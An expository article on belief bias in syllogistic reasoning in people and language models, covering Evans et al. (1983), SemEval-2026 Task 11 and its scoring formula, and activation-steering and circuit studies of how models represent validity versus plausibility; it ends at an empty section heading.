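In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested people on all four combinations of validity and believability. The next table gives example syllogisms and results from the first of their three experiments, as reported in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018).

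| Premises | Conclusion | Valid | Believable | Accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | yes | yes | 92% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | yes | no | 46% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | no | yes | 92% |
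| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | no | no | 8% |

Each pair of premises appears once with each conclusion, so neither the premises nor the conclusion alone shows whether the argument is valid. The third argument is invalid because every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette, but people accepted it as often as the valid argument with the same conclusion. On average, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 65 percentage points, while validity raised it by only 19.

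Participants accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument was valid, but they accepted unbelievable conclusions 38 percentage points more often when it was valid. In all three experiments, Evans and colleagues found that belief had more influence on judgments of invalid syllogisms than of valid ones. One explanation is that people accept a believable conclusion without much thought and examine the argument only when the conclusion seems wrong. Another is that people reason first and fall back on belief when the premises allow the conclusion but don't require it. That would account for the third argument but not for the second, whose conclusion more than half of the participants rejected even though the premises require it.

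Both explanations assume that the 38-point difference reflects better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions. But the difference could also come from a change in how readily people say "valid". Suppose a reader gets some impression of each argument's validity, and this impression is on average one standard deviation stronger for valid arguments. She accepts an argument when the impression exceeds a threshold. With a strict threshold, she might accept 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones, a difference of 34 points. If a believable conclusion lowers her threshold by two standard deviations, she will accept 98% and 84%, a difference of 14 points. She can tell valid arguments from invalid ones equally well in both cases, although the smaller difference makes her seem worse at it.

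Trippas and colleagues applied a model of this kind to 22 studies with 993 participants who had also rated their confidence. Believability mainly affected people's willingness to accept arguments, and generally did not affect how well they distinguished valid from invalid ones. But the pattern varied with reasoning ability, and the 1983 figures do not fit a change in willingness alone. Acceptance rates of 92% for both valid and invalid arguments imply no ability to tell them apart, whereas rates of 46% for valid and 8% for invalid arguments imply considerable ability. The meta-analysis is better evidence about people in general than the four percentages from 1983.

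### People and models on the same problems

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison of people with language models. It appeared in a journal as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). The researchers wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave the same problems to people. They tested Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2, all of which are now old.

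The simplest task used premises that were true, false or made with nonsense words. One problem with a false premise began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." and offered two endings, that seas are bigger than puddles or that they are smaller. The second follows from the premise, even though the first is true. People and models were both highly accurate, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect of content on the accuracy of either, although content had some effect on the models' confidence.

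This result can be compatible with the finding by McKenna and colleagues that GPT-3.5 often answered from memory on one-step inferences, because the random-premise test is harder than the puddle task. It requires a model to say that a familiar fact does *not* follow. In the puddle task, one of the two endings always follows, and the word "if" signals that the premise is a supposition.

Syllogisms produced a clear content effect in people and in every model. As in the table about cigarettes, people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whatever its form. Most were more sensitive to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. With nonsense words, both leaned slightly towards "valid" but still responded to the form of the argument, so nonsense words remove the influence of belief but not every other bias. A model that answers "valid" too often will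 still do well on the valid arguments and badly on the invalid ones.

Lampinen and colleagues also used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one should turn over the D and the 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break it. Most people choose the D, but far more choose the 3 than the 7. People do much better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In that version, they check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

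In the new experiment, people did not score significantly above chance overall, though those who took longer did better, mainly on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and benefited at least as much from realistic rules. Knowledge of the world helps with this task, since anyone familiar with age limits knows where a violation might be. A content effect here means better performance on familiar material, and does not show that the reasoner accepted a conclusion because it was believable.

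### Strong on form, supposedly weak on plausibility

More recent models do far better on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues wrote 40 arguments and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises in the opposite order and one with both changes. They gave all 160 arguments to 14 models under several prompts and settings. Six models averaged more than 95% correct, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 99.6%, while Llama 3.2 1B got 51.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions 99.2% of the time, which is good evidence that belief had little effect on it. Average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 79.1% when the models were shown four worked examples, including one in which a believable conclusion did not follow.

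The researchers also report that the models, including the best ones, were poor at judging plausibility. The models averaged 56.2% on what the researchers call natural language understanding, and the best scored about 52%. But the prompts asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and the researchers scored those answers against a second set of labels for believability. The validity and believability labels agree on 82 of the 160 arguments, so a perfect logician would score 51% on "understanding". The best models' low scores therefore show that they answered the question they were given, and provide no evidence about how well they judge plausibility.

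The study's measure of belief bias has a related problem. It subtracts accuracy on arguments where logic and belief conflict from accuracy on those where they agree. Twelve of the 14 models did better when the two agreed, and the average difference was 10.8 points. However, the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as "unbelievable", so every valid argument about made-up things such as glorps counts as a conflict. The totals in the paper imply that 64 of the 82 agreeing arguments are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones are. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, giving it a belief bias score of 52 points.

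The last column estimates how much of each model's gap comes from this imbalance. It shows the gap the model would have if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual overall rate for each, regardless of belief.

| Model | Reported belief bias | Gap expected without any effect of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 29.8 |
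| Kimi-K2 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 |

Llama 3.2 3B looks the most biased because it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Qwen's gap disappears after the correction. Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.3 70B keep a gap of several points that belief may explain, and Gemma appears resistant to belief because it accepts too many arguments of every kind. Belief bias is therefore smaller in most of these models than reported, but the correction does not remove it from all of them.

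### SemEval-2026 Task 11 and its score

A better-balanced test came from SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing. Task 11 of the 2026 round asked entrants to build systems that judge whether syllogisms are valid regardless of whether they are plausible. One training example, simplified here, has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises: "Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. Therefore, all canines are mammals."

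The organisers supplied 960 training examples in English, split almost equally among the four combinations of validity and plausibility. The first of the four subtasks used English arguments, and the second added irrelevant premises that systems had to identify. The third and fourth repeated these tests in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

Entrants were ranked on a score that rewards accuracy and penalises the content effect:

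score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Both quantities are in percentage points, and ln is the natural logarithm. A system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 95 / (1 + ln 6), or about 34. A system with 80% accuracy and no content effect scores 80 / (1 + ln 1), or 80. The organisers wanted to reward reasoning that does not depend on content, but their formula ranks the second system far above the first even though it makes four times as many mistakes.

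The content effect is the average of two measurements. One compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity, which is what "belief bias" usually means. The other compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, which can differ even when belief has no influence. Three hypothetical systems show the consequences.

| Accuracy on each kind of argument | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
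|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid, implausible | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Invalid, plausible | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Invalid, implausible | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Content effect | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Score | 80 | 34 | 28 |

System 3 makes mistakes only where belief and logic conflict. System 2 accepts invalid arguments slightly too often but treats plausible and implausible ones the same. Yet System 2 still has a "content effect" of 5 and scores only six points higher than System 3.

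The same thing happened with a real program. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) tested a setup in which a language model extracted the structure of each argument and the logic solver Z3 judged it. The setup's content effect was 26.3, but when valid and invalid arguments are considered separately, its accuracy on plausible and implausible ones differed by less than four points on average. Nearly all of the measured effect came from the setup rejecting about half of the valid arguments.

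Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, raise a different objection, that the score punishes small samples too heavily. The English test contained 191 arguments, or about 48 of each kind. Even if a system is equally likely to be right on every argument, its few mistakes will rarely fall evenly across the four groups. The formula for the content effect uses absolute differences, so these accidents cannot cancel out. For a system with true accuracy *a* (as a proportion) and *N* arguments in each group, the expected content effect is approximately

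200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)).

With 98% accuracy and 48 arguments per group, this comes to about 2.3, which gives a score of about 45. An unbiased system therefore loses more than half of its possible score to chance. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the entries in the English subtask with simulated unbiased systems, only four entries had a significantly different content effect.

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard, where two entries with 99.48% accuracy, or one mistake in 191, received a combined score of only 57.68. Another entry with 97.91% accuracy, or four mistakes, received 95.81. Its content effect was only 0.02, which is what one mistake in each of the four groups would produce. Accuracy on each kind of argument is therefore a better basis than the combined score for comparing two imperfect systems on this test.

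### Calling a prover or training the model

Many entrants had a language model translate the argument into a formal notation, then used an ordinary program to judge whether the argument was valid. Kartáč and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 4B, to turn each sentence into a logical formula, and gave the formulas to a theorem prover called Prover9. "All tablets are electronic devices" becomes a formula meaning that for every *x*, if *x* is a tablet then *x* is an electronic device. The prover treats "tablet" as an arbitrary symbol, so the plausibility of the conclusion cannot influence the prover's result.

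The same model also judged the arguments itself, once in English and once as formulas. These are the results on 500 training examples used for development.

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the English argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, Prover9 judges | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |

Their formula gives an unbiased system of the same accuracy an average content effect of about 2.0 with the prover and 3.7 without it, so the prover reduced the effect to roughly the level of chance. Translation alone did not help. The model may have kept using its beliefs, since the formulas still contained recognisable English words, or it may have been bad at reasoning with formulas. Either way, a small model understood these sentences well enough to translate most of them but still misjudged what followed from them.

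Standard syllogisms have only 256 forms, of which 24 are valid in traditional logic, so Muhamad and colleagues used a lookup table instead of a prover. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." A short program then looked up the form in the table. This method scored 100 on the English subtask, and Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also reached 100 with a lookup table.

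Gemini 3 Flash did nearly as well without the table. It judged 98.4% of the English arguments correctly, but its score was only 45.7 because its content effect was 2.1. An unbiased system with the same accuracy would have an average content effect of about 2.0. Muhamad and colleagues nonetheless see plausibility bias in two of its mistakes. They describe one, in which the premises are that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, and the conclusion is that some vehicles are bikes.

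The official label is "invalid", but the model's answer is defensible. Traditional logic assumes that every category in a statement beginning with "all" has members, and Kartáč and colleagues report that the organisers confirmed this assumption for the task. If every bike is a vehicle and there are bikes, then some vehicles are bikes. The argument is invalid only as a syllogism, because its form is not among the 24 valid ones and the conclusion doesn't depend on the first premise. Kartáč and colleagues also attribute six of their own system's ten test errors to differences between traditional syllogistic logic and modern logic, and four to faulty translation. A perfect score therefore required following the organisers' conventions as well as reasoning correctly.

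Faulty translation caused much more trouble for Akinfaderin and Diallo. On its own, their combination of language model and solver classified 97.6% of invalid arguments correctly but only 52.2% of valid ones. A mistranslation usually breaks the chain from premises to conclusion, so it is much more likely to make a valid argument look invalid than the reverse. For example, the model mistranslated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as saying that no humans are made of glass. In another argument, it did not treat things which "belong to the class of birds" as birds.

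Consulting the solver only when five language-model classifiers split three to two gave better results. The classifiers split this way on 76 of the 960 training examples. The solver reversed the majority vote in 30 of these and was right in 19 of the 30, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. The gain is small, but the design makes sense if disagreement among models indicates that the content of an argument is misleading some of them.

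Other entrants trained a model to judge validity directly. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of syllogisms by rule, some with ordinary nouns and others with gibberish. They used these to train mDeBERTa, a language model far smaller than current chatbots. Their method gave extra weight to whichever kind of argument the model was getting wrong, and penalised the model for being more confident about plausible arguments than implausible ones.

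The system scored 100 on the first three subtasks. On the English one, every version scored 100, even the one trained without the special penalties, so the generated examples were evidently enough. The penalties mattered more in the multilingual test, where accuracy was 91.2% without them and 99.0% with the one for uneven confidence. Adding sentence pairs designed to discourage reliance on shared words raised accuracy to 100%, though only two answers were still wrong by then. The researchers also credit the gibberish examples with improving the results, but in the comparisons they give, the scores differ by only one or two answers out of 192.

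Training on abstract versions did not guarantee a high score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced real nouns with placeholders and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. The model had an accuracy of 96.3%, a content effect of 2.15 and a score of 44.9. That effect is below the 3.1 expected from an unbiased system of the same accuracy on the English test, so the low score is not evidence of belief bias. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on a mixture of ordinary and logical language, the best of which scored 27.8.

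Both approaches had more difficulty when the arguments were in 12 languages and included irrelevant premises. The trained system from Shaikh and colleagues was 89.1% accurate and scored 37.8, while the translation method of Muhamad and colleagues was 90.6% accurate and scored 37.9. Some of the difficulty was linguistic. One English argument involved poodles, dogs and canines, but the French version used *chien* for both "dog" and "canine". The premise that all dogs are canines became "all dogs are dogs", so the argument lost one of its three terms.

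When a system calls a prover, a researcher can inspect the formulas and find the sentence that caused an error. A trained classifier gives only a label, and although it succeeds on generated syllogisms, it may not handle other forms of argument. But the prover's answer is reliable only if the sentences are translated correctly into formulas, which requires a good knowledge of English words such as "not", "any" and "only".

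### What it takes to set belief aside

A system that succeeds on the whale and rose arguments shows that it can judge whether a conclusion follows without relying on its beliefs about that conclusion. People need this ability in some settings. A juror, for example, may have to decide whether the evidence supports a charge she already believes. Trippas and colleagues mention courts as a place where the form of an argument matters, but note that relying on prior belief is desirable in many other circumstances.

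Ordinary reading is mostly of the second kind. Someone who finds "All mammals walk" in a textbook should suspect a misprint or look for a restriction to land animals rather than conclude that whales walk. Readers also use their beliefs to interpret sentences, as with the abbreviation "BSE". The participants in the 1983 experiment presumably understood the sentences about cigarettes, even though they accepted an invalid argument 92% of the time. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model does not understand language.

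Passing this test is not conclusive evidence of understanding either. Once an argument is in standard form, a table with 24 entries is enough to determine whether it is valid, without any information about whales or roses. Putting the argument in that form does require some understanding of English, as the premise about humans and glass shows, but very little knowledge of what the nouns mean.

A system that treats every noun as an arbitrary symbol would also reject many inferences that readers rightly make, including the one from Paris to France, unless someone supplied the linking fact. The syllogism tests include every premise the argument needs, so a system never has to select which background knowledge it may use.

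Suppose, contrary to fact, that Paris is in Italy, and that Rosa is in Paris. It follows that Rosa is in Italy, and most readers would add that she is in Europe. To conclude that she is in Europe, they have to set aside their belief about which country Paris is in but keep their belief that Italy is in Europe. A system that answers from memory will put Rosa in France, and one that uses only the premises cannot conclude that she is in Europe.

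## How models represent validity and plausibility

A model that wrongly accepts the argument about roses might have no information about validity, or might have it and fail to use it, and its answer would be the same either way. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers try to tell these cases apart by checking whether those numbers carry information about validity and plausibility while the model processes an argument. They can also alter the numbers that carry this information and see whether the answer changes.

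### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of usually a few thousand numbers for every token, called an activation. Each layer updates these lists, and the model computes the next token from the final one. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

To estimate a direction for "valid", researchers run the model on many arguments and subtract the average activation for invalid arguments from the average for valid ones. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 2) for valid arguments and (1, 2) for invalid ones, the direction would be (5, 0). In a technique called steering, researchers add this direction to the activation for a new argument, moving that activation towards the valid group. If the model's answer changes, the direction affects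 the answer. A difference between the averages isn't enough to show this, because later layers might not use it.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the direction for "valid" were (5, 0) and the direction for "plausible" were (3, 4), their cosine similarity would be 15/25, or 0.6. Adding the "plausible" direction to an activation would also move it 3 units in the "valid" direction, so a believable conclusion could make a model more likely to answer "valid".

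### Overlapping directions

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested whether this kind of overlap explains the content effect. They used ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models labelled syllogisms as valid or invalid. The syllogisms came from a set of 1,280 that covered all 64 combinations of premises and used ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. In a separate task, the models labelled single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", as true or false.

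The researchers took the activation just before each answer and grouped the activations by the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Steering along either direction reversed nearly all of the model's answers on the matching task in late layers, but almost none in early layers.

In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models with the fullest reported results, the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. For comparison, the validity direction had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is more general than another. The overlap between validity and plausibility is substantial, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

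Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction also reversed judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three quarters of the answers in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half. This is not surprising, since the directions overlap and adding one partly adds the other, but it shows that the overlap can change answers.

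The overlap also helped predict the size of the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this effect as the accuracy lost when belief and logic conflict, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. A score of 0 means belief has no influence on the model's answers, and 1 means it determines them completely. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.101). The evidence is moderate because the 57 combinations come from only ten models.

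The alignment between the validity and plausibility directions cannot fully explain the content effect. When the models reasoned step by step, the content effect fell sharply, but the alignment did not change significantly. In Qwen2.5-32B, step-by-step reasoning also moved the activations for "valid" and "invalid" answers further apart, leaving fewer borderline cases. Plausibility would then change fewer answers even if the directions overlapped as much as before.

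| Content effect | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.348 | 0.213 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.096 | 0.014 |
| Direct answer with correction | 0.072 | 0.043 |

The correction in the last row is another form of steering. The researchers subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while it judged validity. They chose the layer where this worked best, so the figures are a best case. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, but its mistakes depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable.

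The reason the directions overlap is unknown. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that they overlap because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises.

### Validity or the word "valid"

These directions may represent something simpler than validity. They are effective in late layers, where the model is close to choosing its answer, and the researchers estimated them from the model's own answers. The "valid" direction might therefore reflect little more than the model's tendency to output the word "valid". Some of the overlap could arise because "valid" and "true" both express approval. The comparisons with harmlessness and generality do not rule out this explanation.

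In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found an inference task where steering worked this way. Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" for every pair of sentences. This was correct for "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong for contradictions such as "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". Steering in a late layer raised the model's accuracy on the contradictions from 0% to 100%, which looks as if it repaired the model's reasoning.

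The researchers then applied the same vector to entailments the model had been labelling correctly. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labelled 298 of the 500 pairs as contradictions. Adding a constant to the score for the word "contradiction" had the same effect as steering. Steering only at the final answer still produced the apparent improvement, while steering only during the written reasoning before it had no effect.

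A preference for one label cannot fully explain the results of the correction that Bertolazzi and colleagues applied. Pushing every answer towards "valid" or "invalid" could eliminate the content effect, but accuracy would approach 42% or 58%, the shares of valid and invalid arguments in their data. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy stayed at 82% with the correction. The correction could still reflect more than the difference between validity and plausibility, because the validity task presents whole arguments and the plausibility task presents single sentences.

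There is also a mathematical reason not to identify a steering vector with a concept, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, set out. For small changes, adding a vector *v* with strength α changes the model's output scores by approximately α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the scores respond to the activation. If *n* is a vector for which *Jn* = 0, then

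*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv*.

The vectors *v* and *v* + *n* therefore steer the model equally well, although they may point in quite different directions. In experiments on traits such as formality and politeness, two methods of estimating a vector gave directions with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but similar effects on the output. The measured angle between validity and plausibility might likewise depend partly on components that don't affect the answer.

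A direction that steers well may not be the best one for detecting a property. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the average activations of two groups can be far apart along a direction, but the groups can still be hard to distinguish if activations within each group vary widely along it.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Another approach is to trace the steps by which a model reaches a conclusion. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) did this for GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They gave it incomplete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C, the correct continuation, with its scores for B.

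They concentrated on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the important heads, they ran the model on an intact argument and on an altered one, for example with the second B replaced by another letter. They then copied individual activations from the intact run into the altered run and checked how far each one restored the preference for C. The process they found has four steps:

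1. Early heads look back to "All A are B" and favour repeating B.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score for B.
4. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the text, where C overtakes B.

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a task like this. Disabling this circuit's heads impaired the model's performance on arguments about letters, and keeping them while disabling all the other heads restored it. The circuit also worked when numbers replaced the letters or "each" replaced "all", so it does not depend on what the terms mean.

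With real words, the circuit was still necessary, and it was sufficient for arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal." But it could not restore full performance on arguments where one premise was false, as in "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond." Kim and colleagues attribute this to other heads that bring in beliefs about the world. The result shows that other heads matter, but if they only interfered with the logic, disabling them should have improved performance.

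A second test gives more direct evidence of interference. The choice between "mortal" and "humans" should not depend on whether the argument is about men or something else. Replacing the subject did not change the average difference between the two scores when the arguments used letters (a fall of 0.00), but when they used words the difference fell by 0.66, a drop about three times the size of the original difference. The effect varied widely across arguments, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and a new subject may introduce word associations as well as beliefs.

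The circuit is also far from a general representation of validity. It was necessary and sufficient for only five of the 15 valid forms tested, including all four where the model preferred the right term at least 60% of the time. On the worst form, the model preferred the right term only 4% of the time. The task included no invalid arguments, so the model could often succeed by suppressing a repeated term and copying another. Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction and contrast it with an expert's use of abstract rules.

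They found compatible patterns in Llama 3.2 1B and two Pythia models, and a variant in two small Qwen models. In larger versions of GPT-2, more heads contributed in more complicated ways. A mechanism that responds to form can evidently coexist with influences from content, at least in models of this size.

### Steering against the content effect

Several of the same researchers later tried to reduce the influence of content on models' reasoning in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim et al., 2025). They used models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and about 16,000 generated syllogisms. Simple classifiers could predict both validity and plausibility from the activations, most accurately about three quarters of the way through the layers. The researchers steered the models at that depth, using the average activation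 before correct answers minus the average before wrong ones.

Adding a fixed amount of this vector helped most models but not Llama 3.2 3B. Adding it improved that model's accuracy on invalid arguments, and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. This looks like the label preference that Yuan and Vlachos found, since adding a vector that improved reasoning should raise accuracy on both kinds of argument.

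The researchers therefore made the direction of steering depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the activation for a new argument with stored activations from labelled training examples. If most of the nearest stored activations come from valid arguments, it steers towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". An earlier method, CAST, chooses the direction by comparing the activation with an average for each group.

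| Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.79% | 17.50 |
| CAST | 81.04% | 15.74 |
| K-CAST | 92.60% | 4.04 |

The content effect here is measured in percentage points and, like the SemEval measure, includes differences between valid and invalid arguments, so it cannot be compared with the figures from Bertolazzi and colleagues.

K-CAST's success shows that the model's activations contain information about validity that its answers do not fully reflect. It does not show that steering taught the model to reason, because K-CAST chooses the steering direction by comparison with labelled examples. The benefits carried over unevenly to other tasks. With fixed steering, accuracy on a test of multi-premise deduction rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

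Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered a model's activations towards those it produces when letters replace the nouns in an argument. They trained small networks to predict those activations from the ordinary version of the argument. They scored models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where belief and logic agree and those where they conflict. On English syllogisms, the average score for six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0. Without further training, the average also rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

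However, all six steered models were more accurate on ordinary English arguments than the unsteered models were on arguments about letters. Removing the content alone cannot explain this. The networks had learned from labelled examples to separate valid from invalid arguments, so they probably helped classify the arguments too. Steering also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, more on factual subjects such as geography than on reasoning subjects.

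Ordinary inference requires choosing between the text and memory, which syllogisms do not test. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes how a single direction in one layer of a model controls this choice. In one example, the right answer is "France" if the instruction is to use prior knowledge and "England" if it is to use the text. The direction came from a model trained on this task, but it also worked in related models without that training. A reader who supposes that Paris is in Italy could not rely on the text alone, because concluding that Paris is in Europe still requires remembering that Italy is in Europe.

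### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence about stronger models comes from mathematics. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked models to grade solutions that had a correct answer but flawed reasoning, such as a missing or misplaced step. Each of the nine leading models solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself, but the best grader, Claude Fable 5, detected only 83.4% of the flawed solutions. People detected 74.5% of those in an easier set.

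The researchers then examined four open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. In GPT-oss-20B, a classifier trained on cases that the model had graded correctly could predict from the model's activations whether the reasoning was valid, with about 89% accuracy. It did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. This could happen if the classifier had learned to predict the model's verdict instead of validity, but a second classifier, whose training included such cases, still scored only about chance on them. The model may therefore have lacked a usable signal that the reasoning in these solutions was invalid, at least one that a simple classifier could detect.

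Sun and colleagues also replaced the activations at the correct answer with activations from an answer that was one too high. This reversed 52% to 86% of the mistaken verdicts, depending on the model. The answer clearly influenced the verdict, although a good grader should also reject a solution whose answer is wrong. The researchers could not repeat these tests on the closed models, so it is unknown whether the same process causes their grading errors.

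## Whether answering from prior knowledge is understanding

Knowing how a model chooses its labels would not settle whether that process amounts to understanding. People who disagree about this often have different abilities in mind. Four imagined systems, each simpler than any real model, help to separate these abilities.

The memory system ignores the premise. It answers "entailment" if it has stored the hypothesis as a fact, "contradiction" if the hypothesis conflicts with its stored facts, and "neutral" if it has no information. The linking system combines the premise with stored facts and follows NIST's rule, so it answers "entailment" only when the premise contributes to the inference. But it cannot drop a stored fact, even one that the text contradicts. The prover translates both sentences into formulas and derives what follows from the words alone. It has full knowledge of English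 vocabulary and grammar but none of geography, history or everyday life. The flexible system normally does what the linking system does. On request, it can use the words alone, or accept a supposition and drop only the facts that conflict with it.

| Premise; hypothesis | Memory | Linking | Prover | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Lyon are in France; Paris is in France | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
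| Rosa was in Paris; Rosa was in France | neutral | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| Rosa likes Paris; Paris is in France | entailment | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Suppose Paris is in Italy, and Rosa is there; Rosa is in France | neutral | entailment | neutral | contradiction |

All four systems give the same label for Paris and Lyon, so that pair does not distinguish them. In the last pair, the linking system infers that Rosa is in France because it keeps the stored location of Paris. The flexible system replaces that location but keeps the general fact that a city lies in only one country, so it can rule out France.

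### Changing the text

The memory system's answer never depends on the text. If someone replaced "Rosa likes Paris" with "Rosa dislikes Paris", a recipe or a blank page, the system would still answer that Paris is in France, so its answer cannot show that it understood the text. McKenna and colleagues go further and write that predictions in inference tasks should rest "solely on general language understanding, not prior knowledge".

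Requiring an answer to depend on the text is different from requiring that it not use memory. The linking system meets the first requirement but not the second, since it has to remember where Paris is to connect Rosa to France. McKenna and colleagues had a good reason to exclude memory from their experiments, because they had deliberately avoided datasets about world knowledge.

Forbidding the use of prior knowledge is too strict as a general condition on understanding. Nairn and colleagues treat recognising inferences as a minimal criterion for understanding language, and they allow those inferences to rest on knowledge of language, assumptions about cooperative speakers, knowledge of the world, or any combination of these.

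Whether the ban makes sense depends on the definition of entailment. The location of Paris never helps to establish an entailment under the strict definition, so a system can ignore it without making errors. Under NIST's rule, however, a system that ignored it would fail to infer a journey to France from a journey to Paris.

No definition of entailment requires the answer to depend on the text, but a test of entailment may. If a hypothesis only has to be very likely, "Paris is in France" should get the same label after every premise that leaves it very likely, and the memory system is right not to change its answer. A tester who wants a result that holds under every definition needs a hypothesis that the system cannot judge from prior knowledge, such as "Rosa was in France on Monday". Under all five definitions in the earlier table, this follows from "Rosa was in France on Monday and Tuesday"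 but not from "Rosa spent Monday and Tuesday in Japan". The memory system answers "neutral" both times.

A system whose answer never changes may still understand the premise. A person who reads "Rosa likes Paris" and then agrees that Paris is in France may have understood the sentence and taken the question to be whether the hypothesis is true. If asked which city Rosa might enjoy visiting, that person would answer correctly. The memory system would fail every such follow-up question because it never reads the premise. Researchers have to ask a real model these follow-up questions before they can conclude that it lacks understanding.

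### What readers bring to a text

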